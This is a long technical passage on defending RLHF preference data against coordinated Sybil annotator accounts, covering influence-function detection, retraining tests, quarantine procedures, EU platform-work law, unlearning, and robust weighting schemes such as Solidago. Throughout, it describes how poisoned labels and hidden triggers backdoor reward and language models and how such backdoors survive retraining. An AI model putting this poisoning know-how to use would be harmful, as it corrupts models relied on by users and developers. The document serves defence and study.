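The evidence for the attack is convincing, and testing only chat would miss the attack's effect on safety. The evidence for cleaning is weaker. Removing comparisons by feature score improved safety by less than two percentage points, while flipping 0.5% of labels at random appeared to improve it by almost one point in the smaller model. Ranking comparisons by reward margin, which is essentially loss-based filtering, did no better on safety than random removal for the smaller model and hardly better for the larger one.

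Shi and colleagues have not shown that SAFER can catch coordinated accounts. They chose which labels to flip themselves, used no annotator accounts, and tested cleaning on the original data rather than trying to recover planted labels. A developer would also need features for the attacker's subject, such as praise for a company, and the researchers leave themes beyond safety to future work.

Correct labels can also receive low scores. One prompt asked how to "poison the atmosphere in a story". The chosen answer gave writing advice, while the rejected one refused to discuss poisoning living beings. The comparison scored −1.39, as if the label had favoured a dangerous answer. If a filter removed enough comparisons like this one, the model would learn to refuse harmless requests.

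Other methods rely on consensus, such as COBRA, which Haider and colleagues proposed in *A framework for mitigating malicious RLHF feedback in LLM training using consensus based reward* (2025). Shi and colleagues group COBRA with methods that filter data by rules of thumb or by combining several models, and object that these may discard unusual but valuable labels. Shi and colleagues report no test of COBRA against coordinated accounts. A developer considering COBRA should look for one, because a Sybil group tries to fake consensus. If one party controls 29 of 100 accounts and the developer splits the accounts at random into ten groups, each group will contain about three of that party's accounts. Ten models, each trained on one group's labels, could then agree on the wrong ranking.

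Two further methods deal with unreliable labels in general. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), two reward models filter each other's training data, which raised the RewardBench score by up to 9.94 points when 40% of the labels were noisy. Random errors are unlikely to mislead both models in the same way, but labels from a coordinated group can. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates each annotator's reliability and gives more weight to labels with strong consensus. Like the Dawid-Skene model, a method of this kind risks giving accounts more weight because they agree with one another.

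### Estimating each label's effect

Influence functions estimate how the model's performance on a trusted set would change if one label counted slightly more in training. The formula is:

influence of label d = −∇L(V)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(d)

Here ℓ(d) is the loss on the label and L(V) is the loss on the trusted set V. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises a loss fastest. H measures how firmly all the training labels together hold the parameters in place. The last two terms give how the label moves the model, up to a sign, and the first term determines whether that movement raises or lowers the loss on V. A positive result means the label is harmful because it raises that loss.

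*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) made the calculation practical for large reward models by compressing each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 labels, the compression took 11.1 hours, and computing all the scores then took 92 seconds. The developer can therefore test many trusted sets, one for each sensitive topic, with little extra computation.

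The detection test used reward models based on Llama-3-8B and trained on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one experiment, 6.56% of the labels were flipped to favour longer answers. In another, 4.17% were flipped to favour flattering or overly agreeable answers. The trusted set for the first experiment contained 2,629 comparisons won by concise answers, and the set for the second contained 171 won by answers without flattery.

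| | Labels favouring length | Labels favouring flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flipped label scores as more harmful than an unflipped one | 80% | 71% |
| Same figure for other methods that score labels | about 60% | about 60% |

Random guessing would give 50%. The method also caught more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same false-alarm rate. On the original data, with no planted flips, people judged 47 of the 100 labels that looked most harmful to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 picked at random.

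These results justify reading the labels with the highest scores, but not removing them automatically. If the scores of flipped and unflipped labels followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that caught half of the labels favouring flattery would also flag about 22% of the rest, and only about one in 11 flagged labels would be planted. Min and colleagues also knew which bias they were looking for and built the trusted sets to expose it. The 80% figure fell to 62% when they looked for the length bias using trusted comparisons from a different dataset. They didn't test annotator accounts, whether coordinated or not.

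### Adding up the scores by account

A single label's score is weak evidence, but a developer can add up the scores of all an account's labels on a topic. In the running example with a 5% Sybil share, the model gives A a 66.5% chance on the target, while 70% of the labels in a large trusted set would favour A, so a label for B is harmful and a label for A is helpful. A label for B also moves the model about twice as far, because the model gives B a lower probability. If each label for A scores −1, each label for B scores about +2.

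| Account | Target labels for A | Target labels for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil | 0 | 4 | +8 |
| Typical honest annotator | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Honest annotator who prefers B | 0 | 4 | +8 |
| All five Sybil accounts | 0 | 20 | +40 |

To judge whether a total is unusual, the developer can shuffle the account codes among the labels on that topic 1,000 times and count how often an account with the same number of labels reaches that total. Shuffling allows for busy accounts having larger totals. Some honest accounts will still look extreme because the developer is testing every account at once.

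In this simplified case, the totals give the same information as a count of votes for B. Influence scores are more useful when the developer knows that a model has a bias but not which labels caused it, since labels on related topics may also contribute.

The trusted set has to be chosen carefully because 66.5% and 70% are so close that a random sample of 50 trusted labels would fall on the wrong side of 66.5% almost a third of the time. The signs of all the scores would then flip, and honest labels for A would look harmful. Min and colleagues found that 50 trusted comparisons could be enough, but they had selected comparisons that all pointed the same way. A developer can do the same by including only comparisons in which vetted people chose the even-handed answer. The scores then measure departure from that policy, and every honest vote for B counts as harmful by design.

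Influence functions also understate the effect of large groups of labels, because the formula describes a tiny change in one label's weight. For the five accounts at a 5% share, the sum of the individual effects predicts that removing their labels would raise the target margin by 0.15, close to the true 0.16. At a 40% share, the predicted increase is 0.69, but the true increase is 1.17.

### Retraining without a suspect group

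The most direct test is to train the reward model with and without a suspect group's labels and compare the margins. In the running example, removing the five accounts should raise the margin on the target comparisons from 0.69 to 0.85 and leave other margins unchanged, since the accounts label everything else honestly. In a real model the comparisons share parameters, so the change may be smaller, and some of it may spread to rival products.

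1. Before training, choose target comparisons, control comparisons about rival products, and further controls on unrelated subjects. None should appear in the training data.
2. Train several reward models on all the labels, each with a different random starting point and order of data.
3. Train the same number without the suspect group's labels.
4. Repeat step 3 with random groups of accounts that have labelled as many comparisons on the same topics.
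5. Compare the average change in the margin on the target with the change on the controls.

Several runs are necessary because two models trained on identical data will not give identical margins. Suppose the average margin on the target has a standard deviation of 0.1 across such runs. The expected difference of 0.16 then compares with this chance variation as follows.

| Runs with the group and runs without it | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors |
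|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| 3 of each | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 5 of each | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| 10 of each | 0.04 | 3.6 |

A single pair of runs would not show that the labels changed the model, but ten runs of each kind would give strong evidence. A developer should first train a few models on the full dataset to measure how much results actually vary between runs.

The random groups in step 4 test whether removing any five accounts would have had the same effect. Removing five honest accounts from the running example would typically move the target margin by only about 0.02 in either direction. If the suspect group were no different from 19 random groups, it would have a one in 20 chance of causing the largest change. Five runs for each of the 20 groups makes 100 training runs, so it makes sense to use a small model or to train only a small set of added parameters, which Min and colleagues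 did on a single graphics card.

Retraining is much less practical for testing single accounts. Removing one of the five changes the margin by 0.03, and with the variation assumed above, it would take about 200 runs with the account and 200 without it for that difference to reach three standard errors. Accounts that supply far more labels are easier to test. Wu and colleagues note that only 70 annotators produced a public safety dataset of about 330,000 items, so four of them could poison nearly 6% of it. They recommend spreading the work over many annotators, which limits what one account can do but also makes each account's effect harder to measure.

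How the developer picked the group matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose all 100 accounts are honest and each labels four target comparisons. If the developer searches for the five accounts that most favour B, those five will typically have chosen B on about 16 of their 20 comparisons. Removing them raises the margin by about 0.13, almost as much as removing five Sybil accounts. If the developer suspected the group because of its labels, they should therefore choose the comparison groups with the same kind of search, such as a search for the five accounts that most favour a rival product.

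## Quarantining suspect accounts and their labels

Retraining with and without a group's labels can show that those labels changed the reward model, but labels from a few honest annotators who share an unusual taste would change it too. A developer therefore often has to act before knowing whether the accounts are Sybils. Quarantine lets the developer keep the labels out of training immediately and restore them if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

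### Why most flagged accounts are honest

Suppose 20 of a platform's 1,000 accounts are Sybils. A test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest accounts.

| | Sybil accounts | Honest accounts | Sybils as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Flagged by the first test | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Flagged by a second test too, if its errors are independent | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
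| Flagged by a second test too, if it repeats half of the first test's false alarms | 16.2 | 24.5 | 40% |

The first test flags 67 accounts, and only 18 of them are Sybils. The false-alarm rate is low, but it applies to 980 people. A developer who banned every flagged account would ban almost three honest annotators for each Sybil.

A second test with the same error rates raises the share to 87%, but only if it makes its mistakes on different people. An honest annotator with unusual tastes can fail any test based on labels, so the second test should use another kind of evidence, such as payment records. Requiring an account to fail both tests misses about four of the 20 Sybils, compared with two for the first test alone. It makes sense to hold an account's labels when it fails one test and to remove them only if it fails both.

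Holding the labels of 67 accounts takes 6.7% of the data out of training for a few weeks, if every account produces the same number of labels. Deleting the labels is much harder to undo. Investigators need them to compare the accounts with others that come under suspicion later, and to work out what earlier models learned from them. An immediate ban costs an honest worker their income and alerts a dishonest party, who can then switch to other accounts.

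### The procedure in order

Published guidance supports parts of a quarantine procedure. MITRE recommends cleaning the data before training, and again at intervals if the model keeps learning from new data. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, the Platform Work Directive, regulates decisions about workers' accounts. The order, thresholds and time limits in the table are judgments based on the evidence about detection and poisoning, except where the last column names a source.

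| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides | Time limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the dataset version | One credible flag | Data engineer on duty | Same day | MITRE on provenance and checksums |
| 2. Keep the account's new labels out of training | One credible flag | Data engineer on duty | Same day | Reasoned |
| 3. Hold its past labels | One credible flag | Data-quality lead | Next day | Reasoned |
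| 4. Extend the search to linked accounts | A shared payee or device, or a referral | Data-quality lead, with the platform | Day 3 | Reasoned |
| 5. Preserve evidence | One credible flag | Platform or vendor, at the developer's request | Request on day 1 | Reasoned; MITRE on restricting access |
| 6. Have vetted people re-judge a sample | Enough labels on the suspected topic | People outside the investigation | Day 10 | Reasoned |
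| 7. Decide | Two independent kinds, one of them not based on labels, to call an account a Sybil | Two reviewers for the labels, the platform for the account | Day 14 | EU directive for the account, otherwise reasoned |
| 8. Release, reduce in weight or remove | The written decision | Data-quality lead | Next dataset version | MITRE on removal and repair, otherwise reasoned |
| 9. Record the reason | All of the above | The reviewers | Day of the decision | EU directive for the account, otherwise reasoned |

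Freezing the dataset means saving an exact copy under a new version number. The developer does this because labels keep arriving during an investigation, and a test that compares models trained with and without a group's labels must start from the same data for both. To hold labels, the developer marks them as held and has the training code skip them. The labels stay in the dataset, so the developer can release them later by changing one field.

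The developer can usually keep a suspect account open at the same pay while quarantining its new labels. This protects an honest annotator's income and gives the investigators more evidence. If the annotator turns out to be honest, the developer gets all the labels it paid for.

The search for linked accounts needs a limit, because if each held account led to three more, three rounds would turn one suspect into 40. A shared payee is enough to extend the hold to another account, but a shared network address justifies only reviewing that account's labels. An account linked to the original suspect only through other accounts should stay out of quarantine unless there is separate evidence against it.

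Although evidence is listed fifth, the developer should ask vendors on the first day to preserve it, because some keep screen captures for only a week. The developer should ask for the payment links, device records, session times and results of past identity checks. MITRE advises limiting access to training data to approved users, and the developer should restrict access to this evidence in the same way because it contains personal data about people who are mostly innocent.

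The reviewers in step 7 should include someone who did not design or run the test that raised the flag. The developer can decide what to do with the labels, but the platform decides what to do with the account because it has the contract with the worker. Under the directive, the people who oversee a platform's automated decisions must have the training and authority to overrule those decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

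Label holds and account suspensions need different time limits. A label hold doesn't harm the worker if work and pay continue, so it can reasonably last until the next training run. Two weeks is a sensible maximum for a suspension, with one extension if new evidence has appeared. If the evidence is still inconclusive after that, the platform should restore the account, even if the developer keeps some of the account's labels out of training.

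### Re-judging a sample

In step 6, vetted people relabel the comparisons without seeing the original labels or account codes, and with the two answers in a new random order. The sample should include an equal number of comparisons on the same topic from unsuspected accounts, so that the judges can't tell which ones are under suspicion.

Suppose one account has labelled ten target comparisons, and the vetted people agree after discussion that A is better on all ten. An honest annotator chooses A 70% of the time, so they would match the trusted answer on about seven and have only a 0.16% chance of matching on two or fewer. An account that always chooses B matches on none. A subtler account might deliberately choose B half the time and label honestly otherwise. It would then have a 35% chance of matching on each comparison and only a 26% chance of matching on two or fewer, so catching it takes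 a larger sample.

| Target comparisons re-judged | Matches that count as a failure | Honest annotator fails | Account that pushes B half the time fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 or fewer | 0.16% | 26% |
| 20 | 7 or fewer | 0.13% | 60% |
| 40 | 18 or fewer | 0.09% | 93% |

Under random assignment, each account in the running example has labelled only about four target comparisons. Reviewers can pool the labels of several accounts, but only if something other than their labels links them. They can also send a held account more comparisons about the product, since its answers can't reach the reward model during the hold. Reviewers should mix these with ordinary tasks, because a sudden run could reveal the investigation.

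The trusted answer has to come from several people. If a single vetted person re-judges the ten comparisons and, like other honest annotators, chooses A only 70% of the time, an honest account fails 1.7% of the time, about ten times as often. Worse, an account that always chooses B fails only 38% of the time. The check should leave out comparisons on which the vetted people still disagree after discussion.

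The sample should also exclude the labels that led the developer to flag the account. If the developer flagged an account because it chose B ten times, re-judging those ten comparisons mostly repeats the first test.

Even with a good sample, re-judging can't distinguish a Sybil account from an honest annotator with a minority preference. If 30% of honest annotators reliably prefer B, about 15 of the 49 honest people on the list will fail alongside the 18 Sybils, so only a little over half of the accounts that fail will be Sybils. More than 15 honest people will fail if the first test also looked at votes for B. A failed sample is therefore a good enough reason to keep an account's labels on hold, but not to close the account.

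### Releasing, reducing or removing labels

The reviewers have to make one decision about the labels and another about the account.

| Finding | Labels | Account |
|---|---|---|
| The sample looks normal | Release all | Clear it, and delete personal data that is no longer needed |
| Unusual taste, but a separate person | Release all | Clear it, and record the finding so that the same test doesn't flag it again |
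| Careless work on many topics | Reduce in weight, or relabel | Offer training, then check again |
| One party runs several accounts | Remove all | Refer to the platform for closure |
| Still unclear after the time limit | Release ordinary labels, and relabel those on the suspected topic | Restore it |

When one party clearly runs several accounts, there is reason to remove all their labels, because the party may have had a second target that the developer hasn't found. In the running example, this means also removing 980 honest labels on other subjects, out of the five accounts' 1,000. The safest way to replace the labels is to assign the same comparisons at random to other accounts.

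Reducing the weight of doubtful labels limits their effect without removing it. Halving the weight of the five accounts' labels raises the margin on the target from 0.69 to 0.76, about halfway to the clean value of 0.85. If all of an attacker's accounts had half weight, the attacker would need 45 of the 100 accounts to reverse the margin, instead of 29. Halving the weight is a reasonable response to carelessness but a poor substitute for a decision about a suspected attack, because the account keeps half its influence whether its owner is honest or an attacker.

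The record should state which test flagged the account, what the reviewers saw, which explanation they accepted, and which dataset versions changed. It should cover released accounts too, so that the developer can measure how often each test's flags are wrong. For example, reviewers might clear 50 of the 60 accounts that one test flags over a year.

### Models already trained on the labels

Removing labels doesn't repair models already trained on them, so the developer first has to find those models. The developer can use the dataset version stored with each label to find the reward models trained on that version, and then find the language models trained with those reward models' scores. Other models may have been trained on those language models' answers. With direct preference optimization, the language model is trained directly on the dataset.

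How urgently the developer should act depends on the damage. At a Sybil share of 5%, the reward model still prefers A on the target comparisons, so replacing it can wait for the next scheduled training run. If that preference has reversed, or if a hidden trigger produces harmful answers, the developer should stop using the reward model and switch the product back to an earlier language model while it trains a new one.

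Retraining the reward model without the removed labels is the most reliable repair, if the developer has found enough of the false ones. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with image classifiers in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. In one experiment, they added a small pattern of white pixels to 1% of the training images and labelled them all as the same class. Retraining without the altered images they had identified did not help until they had found about 80% of them. In the other, they swapped half of the labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. Retraining then improved the classifier steadily as they identified more of the false labels.

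False preference labels without a trigger should behave more like the second case. Suppose 40 of the 100 accounts are Sybils and the margin on the target is −0.32. If the developer finds and removes 20 of them, the margin rises to 0.10. Removing 30 raises it to 0.41, and removing all 40 restores it to 0.85. Each removal helps because honest labels on the same comparisons counteract the false ones.

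There are no honest labels to counteract a hidden trigger. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, poisoning 0.5% of the conversations was enough to mislead the reward model on most pairs containing the trigger. If 5% of the conversations were poisoned and a developer found and removed nine in ten of them, the remaining 0.5% would still leave the reward model badly damaged after retraining. Schoepf and Foster (2024) make the same point about poisoned data in general in *Potion*, because the unidentified part brings the trigger back.

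The language model needs retraining too, preferably from a copy saved before the suspect labels affected it. Starting from the poisoned model is risky because the drift penalty holds the new model close to the poisoned one. With a 40% Sybil share and β at 0.1, further training with a clean reward model would in theory make A 190 times as likely as B, compared with 4,800 times from a clean start. Real training may stop well before that point. It also has little effect on how the model responds to prompts outside the training set, and the developer probably has no prompts containing the attacker's trigger.

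#### Unlearning

Full retraining is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make a trained model forget part of its data. These methods have worked poorly on poisoned data. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of them on an image classifier and on GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. None fully removed the poison, even when given every poisoned example and up to 10% of the original training compute. A real developer would rarely know all of the poisoned examples.

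The outcome depended on the attack. In an attack meant to lower an image classifier's overall accuracy, poisoning 1.5% of the data cut accuracy to 81.7%. Continuing to train on the clean data raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. Reversing the training steps for the poisoned examples left the model no better than guessing among the ten classes. Continued training typically failed against targeted attacks, which aim at particular outputs and are more like an attempt to promote one product.

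Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, and they move it in a direction that clean data hardly affects. The second reason applies well to hidden triggers but may apply less to the running example, where many honest labels concern the same product.

A method that weakens the parameters most closely tied to the identified poison did better in one of Goel and colleagues' experiments, removing the effect of the pixel pattern when they had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. But it failed completely on the swapped labels and lowered accuracy on unaffected images by about nine percentage points on one dataset. Schoepf and Foster refined the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%, but their work also concerns triggers. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning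 methods, found that success varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack.

*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) describes a procedure for RLHF that first reduces the influence of selected training data on the reward model. It then uses the corrected scores to fine-tune the language model on the affected prompts, while keeping its behaviour on other prompts close to what it was. This fits the problem well because it repairs both models. However, the procedure is meant to improve poor answers, which is easier than undoing an attack that somebody has tried to hide.

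#### Further training

Ordinary further training has removed some planted behaviours. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), training on as few as 100 examples of the desired behaviour cut a backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that training on harmless code removed a backdoor even though the code never contradicted the trigger. That test counted the backdoor as present only if the model reproduced a long key exactly, so a small change was enough to break it.

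Other behaviours survived.

- In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters had learned to refuse requests about certain groups. After 150 passes over 1,000 examples about cricket, it still refused between 19% and 27% of the time, depending on the group.
- In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), training with 10,000 preference pairs about mathematics weakened an attack on a small reasoning model, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. The model also became worse at its ordinary tasks.
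- In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), one backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model appeared in at least one of 32 attempts 92% of the time after fine-tuning on examples. Two later stages of training, one of them direct preference optimization, left that figure almost unchanged. A backdoor with a rarer trigger stood at 13% after the first stage and 11% after the last.

Further training seems to work best when it includes examples that contradict the planted behaviour. A developer who knows that the attack concerned one product can supply these, but not one who suspects a trigger without knowing the phrase. General safety training gives little assurance in that case. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), backdoors can resist fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against attacks, and they persist most in the largest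 models. Success on a small model may therefore not carry over to a commercial one.

Most of these experiments planted behaviour through pretraining or example answers, or used image classifiers, so they are indirect evidence about Sybil accounts. They support retraining where the developer can afford it, and using unlearning or corrective training as a stopgap.

#### Testing the repaired model

After any repair, the developer should repeat the tests that revealed the damage, using new comparisons, on both the reward model and the language model. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that most methods passed a standard test of forgetting, which checks whether an example was in the training data, even though the poison still had an effect. For preference data, the margin on the target comparisons is a better measure. The repaired reward model passes if its margin lies within the chance variation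 of several models trained without the suspect labels. The language model's answers about the product should be similar to a clean model's.

### Pay, notice and appeals

A mistaken suspension can seriously harm an annotator. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. They earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. At that wage and those hours, a two-week unpaid suspension costs a worker $870. For the 49 honest people in the opening example, the total is about $43,000.

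The platform should continue to offer paid work while it holds a worker's labels. If it has to suspend an account and later clears the worker, it can pay their average earnings for the suspension. It should pay for completed work by default, and any refusal needs its own evidence.

#### What European law requires

The Platform Work Directive applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based. Its rules on automated management also cover self-employed people, and its introduction mentions online platforms that distribute small tasks such as tagging. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Four articles are relevant to suspect accounts.

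| Article | Rule for platforms | Consequence for an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Automated systems may not process private conversations, infer political opinions or ethnic origin, or identify a worker by searching stored biometric data | Limits the search for links between accounts |
| 9 | Workers must know the grounds for suspension or refused pay, and the main factors in automated decisions | The platform has to publish its rules on multiple accounts and slanted labels in advance |
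| 10 | A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account | A score can't close an account |
| 11 | Written reasons are due by the day the decision takes effect, and a reply to a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. | The evidence has to be ready before the suspension starts |

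Article 7 complicates tests on political topics, because a program that counts how often an account favours one candidate comes close to inferring the annotator's political opinions. A platform should take legal advice before running such a test, and it might restrict the analysis to groups of accounts that payment records have already linked. Article 11 has an exception for workers who count as business users under a separate EU regulation.

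These rules still apply when a human makes the final decision. The European Union defines automated decision-making systems as those that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on workers, which includes a test that only recommends a suspension to a reviewer. The rules may not cover holding an account's labels if the worker's tasks and pay stay the same, since this has little effect on the worker. That would change if the held labels lowered the account's quality score and the platform then offered it fewer tasks.

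Article 22 of the GDPR is narrower than the directive. It gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Where the exception is based on a contract or consent, they can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision. A platform could argue that even a brief human check takes a suspension outside the article, whereas the directive also covers systems that only support the decision.

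Gaudio and Nogarede (2025), in *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, examined workplace enforcement of the GDPR in ten EU countries and found it limited and uneven, with hardly any cases on Article 22 outside the platform economy. Annotators therefore can't count on a regulator to correct a wrongful suspension quickly, which makes the platform's own appeal process more important.

#### How much to tell a suspect

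Explaining in detail why an account was flagged can help an attacker. An attacker who learns which comparisons were shared items will answer them honestly next time, and one with many accounts can use appeals to find the thresholds. But when only 27% of flagged accounts are Sybils, most of the people flagged are innocent, and they can't defend themselves without knowing what they are accused of.

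The platform can explain the reason for a suspension without revealing how to avoid the test. For example, it can tell a worker that the account shares a payee with four others and that its choices on one subject differ from those of other annotators. The worker can then explain that the payee is a spouse, or ask for a new identity check. The platform can withhold the list of comparisons and the exact threshold, since the directive requires the main factors and their relative importance. An attacker would learn that the platform can see shared payees, but would need a separate payee for every account to hide that link.

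If a label hold doesn't affect the worker, the developer can preserve the evidence before notifying them. Once the investigation affects the worker's pay or access to work, the case for secrecy is much weaker, and an attacker will notice the change anyway.

#### Dialects, regions and minority opinions

Annotators from one region may share a dialect, a training session and a network address, and they may prefer answers that the developer's own staff find odd. A test for coordination may therefore wrongly flag them more often than other annotators, and an overall error rate can hide this. Suppose a test wrongly flags 14% of honest annotators from a region that supplies a tenth of the workforce, and 4% of those from elsewhere. The overall rate is still 5%, but that region accounts for 14 of every 50 false alarms.

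The developer should compare flag rates by country, language and vendor, using information it already has. Vetted judges should include people who speak the dialect or know the region, because a panel with a single background can mistake its own taste for the right answer. If the judges split the same way the annotators do, the comparison has no trusted answer and shouldn't count against anyone.

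Someone other than the original reviewer should hear an appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the developer has to restore the account and its labels, and check the other accounts that the same test flagged for the same reason. If the developer has already trained a model without those labels, it should include them when training the next version.

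## Training so that undetected accounts do little harm

Some Sybil accounts will pass every check, and the developer will unknowingly train on their labels. The developer can still limit the harm, either by restricting how much each account counts or by changing the loss so that false labels matter less.

### Limits on each account's weight

A platform can cap the number of tasks an account takes, but a developer with a finished dataset can only change how much each label counts. The developer can multiply each label's loss by a weight, and lower the weights for any account whose total exceeds a cap. Suppose annotators in the running example picked their own tasks, and one Sybil account labelled 115 of the 400 target comparisons, always choosing B. Without a cap, the reward margin is about zero. With a cap of 8 on each account's total weight per topic, each of the 115 labels has a weight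 of 0.07, and the margin rises to 0.76. The cap barely affects honest accounts, because they average about three labels each on the topic.

The cap does nothing against a party that has 29 accounts with four target labels each. Giving new accounts less weight helps if the party opened its accounts recently. If new accounts get a quarter of the normal weight, the party would need 62 of the 100 accounts to reverse the margin, instead of 29. But honest newcomers also lose three quarters of their influence.

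Giving every account the same total weight can help an attacker who has many accounts with few labels each. Suppose 16 honest accounts have each labelled 25 comparisons on a topic, and 12 Sybil accounts have each labelled two. The Sybil accounts supplied about 6% of the labels, but they would get about 43% of the weight if every account counted equally on that topic.

| Weighting | Sybil share of the weight | Reward margin |
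|---|---|---|
| Every label counts the same | 5.7% | 0.66 |
| No account counts for more than 8 labels | 15.8% | 0.36 |
| Every account counts the same | 42.9% | −0.41 |

Even the cap shifts some influence to small accounts, because it takes weight from busy ones. A developer can reduce this by applying the cap to each payee instead of each account, so that five annotator accounts paid through one bank account share a single cap.

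### Medians instead of means

A developer can also estimate a reward margin separately from each account's labels, then take the mean or median of the estimates. In the table below, five accounts have labelled comparisons on one topic, and each Sybil account replaces the honest account with the highest margin.

| Sybil accounts | The five margins | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
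| 1 | −10, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | −1.34 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −10, −10, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | −3.54 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −10, −10, −10, 0.6, 0.8 | −5.72 | −10 |

One extreme account reverses the mean but hardly moves the median. If three of the five accounts are Sybils, the middle estimate is the attacker's, so the median offers no protection. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026), which deals with dishonest evaluators of model outputs, lists the median and the trimmed mean as widely used remedies for the weakness of plain averages. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. With one Sybil account in the table, it would be 0.77.

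An estimate of −10 is realistic, because the margin estimated from an account that always chooses B falls without limit unless the developer adds a penalty. In ordinary training on pooled labels, the same account can't exaggerate its preference, since each label is one vote for A or B. Averaging separate estimates instead of pooling the labels would therefore make the attack easier. Combining the estimates safely requires a median or something similar.

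The median can also fail well before Sybil accounts form a majority, because honest annotators who prefer B fall on the same side of it as the Sybils. If 30% of honest annotators reliably prefer B, the median account prefers B once the Sybil share passes 28.6%, the same threshold as for pooled labels. The median helps more if each honest annotator wavers, choosing A 70% of the time. With four target labels per account, the median account then favours B only when about 46 of the 100 accounts are Sybils, although its labels are already evenly split between A and B at about 25.

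Even without an attack, the median discards information. If 70% of annotators reliably prefer A, the middle account is one of them, and the combined estimate does not reflect the other 30%. Estimates based on four labels per account are also very rough. About a quarter of honest accounts would choose A all four times and appear certain.

### Solidago

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete system that limits each person's influence. The system runs Tournesol, a platform where volunteers are shown two YouTube videos and indicate which they would recommend more widely. Anyone can join, so fake accounts are a danger.

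Solidago first gives every user a trust score between 0 and 1. Users with an email address at a domain that makes multiple accounts difficult, such as that of the World Health Organization, start with full trust. Others gain trust when trusted users vouch for them. If a fully trusted user vouches for m people, each receives:

trust from one vouch = 0.8 / (5 + m)

One vouch for one person is worth 0.13. Someone who vouches for 1,000 fake accounts gives each of them only 0.0008, or about 0.8 in total. The fake accounts can vouch for one another, but Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches can never add more than four times that user's own trust to the whole system. An attacker can still admit any number of accounts, but they share a limited amount of trust, which addresses Douceur's objection to vouching.

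Solidago then turns trust into voting rights, separately for each video. Users without trust still get a small vote, but the extra voting rights for low-trust users can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of everyone who compared the video. If 30 fully trusted users and 1,000 untrusted accounts compare a video, the untrusted accounts share 5 votes out of 35, or 14%. If only five trusted users compare it, the untrusted accounts share 2.5 votes out of 7.5, or 33%. Videos that few trusted users compare are therefore the most exposed, like products that few honest annotators see.

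Finally, Solidago learns a set of scores from each user's comparisons, puts the sets on a common scale, and combines them. For each video, the combined score is the value m that minimizes:

m² / (2L) + Σ (voting right × distance from the user's score to m)

The distance term is slightly adjusted for uncertainty. A user's pull on m is never stronger than their voting right, however extreme their score, and the first term pulls m back towards zero, so adding a user can shift the combined score by at most L times their voting right. Tournesol sets L at 0.1, so one fully trusted user can move a video from 0 to about 10 on the public scale, which runs from −100 to 100. The bound grows with total voting rights, so 1,000 untrusted accounts with a combined voting right of 5 could in the worst case move the video to 45. The bound covers only this last step, although Solidago uses similar limits when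 it puts scores on a common scale.

Hoang and colleagues tested the system on simulated users. The untrustworthy ones scored every video the opposite way from the honest consensus and vouched only for one another. With a small L, the final scores still correlated positively with the true ones, apparently even when most users were untrustworthy (the paper has "trustworthy" here, which seems to be a slip). When most users were trustworthy, tighter limits (a smaller L) made the scores less accurate.

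The simulation assumed that everyone who started with full trust was honest. Its attackers were also much cruder than one who labels honestly except when a particular product is involved. Solidago has run on Tournesol since September 2023, with more than 10,000 active users and 190,000 comparisons. This shows that the system is practical but doesn't measure how well it resists a real attack.

A reward model's task is harder than Solidago's because it must score answers that nobody has compared. A developer could use Solidago's trust scores and voting rights to weight labels, but the proof about Solidago's final scores would not apply to a neural network trained on those labels.

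### Rules that make lying pointless

An annotator who understands how a developer combines labels may exaggerate to get the result they want. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats data collection as a problem of designing rules that still work when participants try to manipulate them. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can get an outcome they like better by misreporting their preferences.

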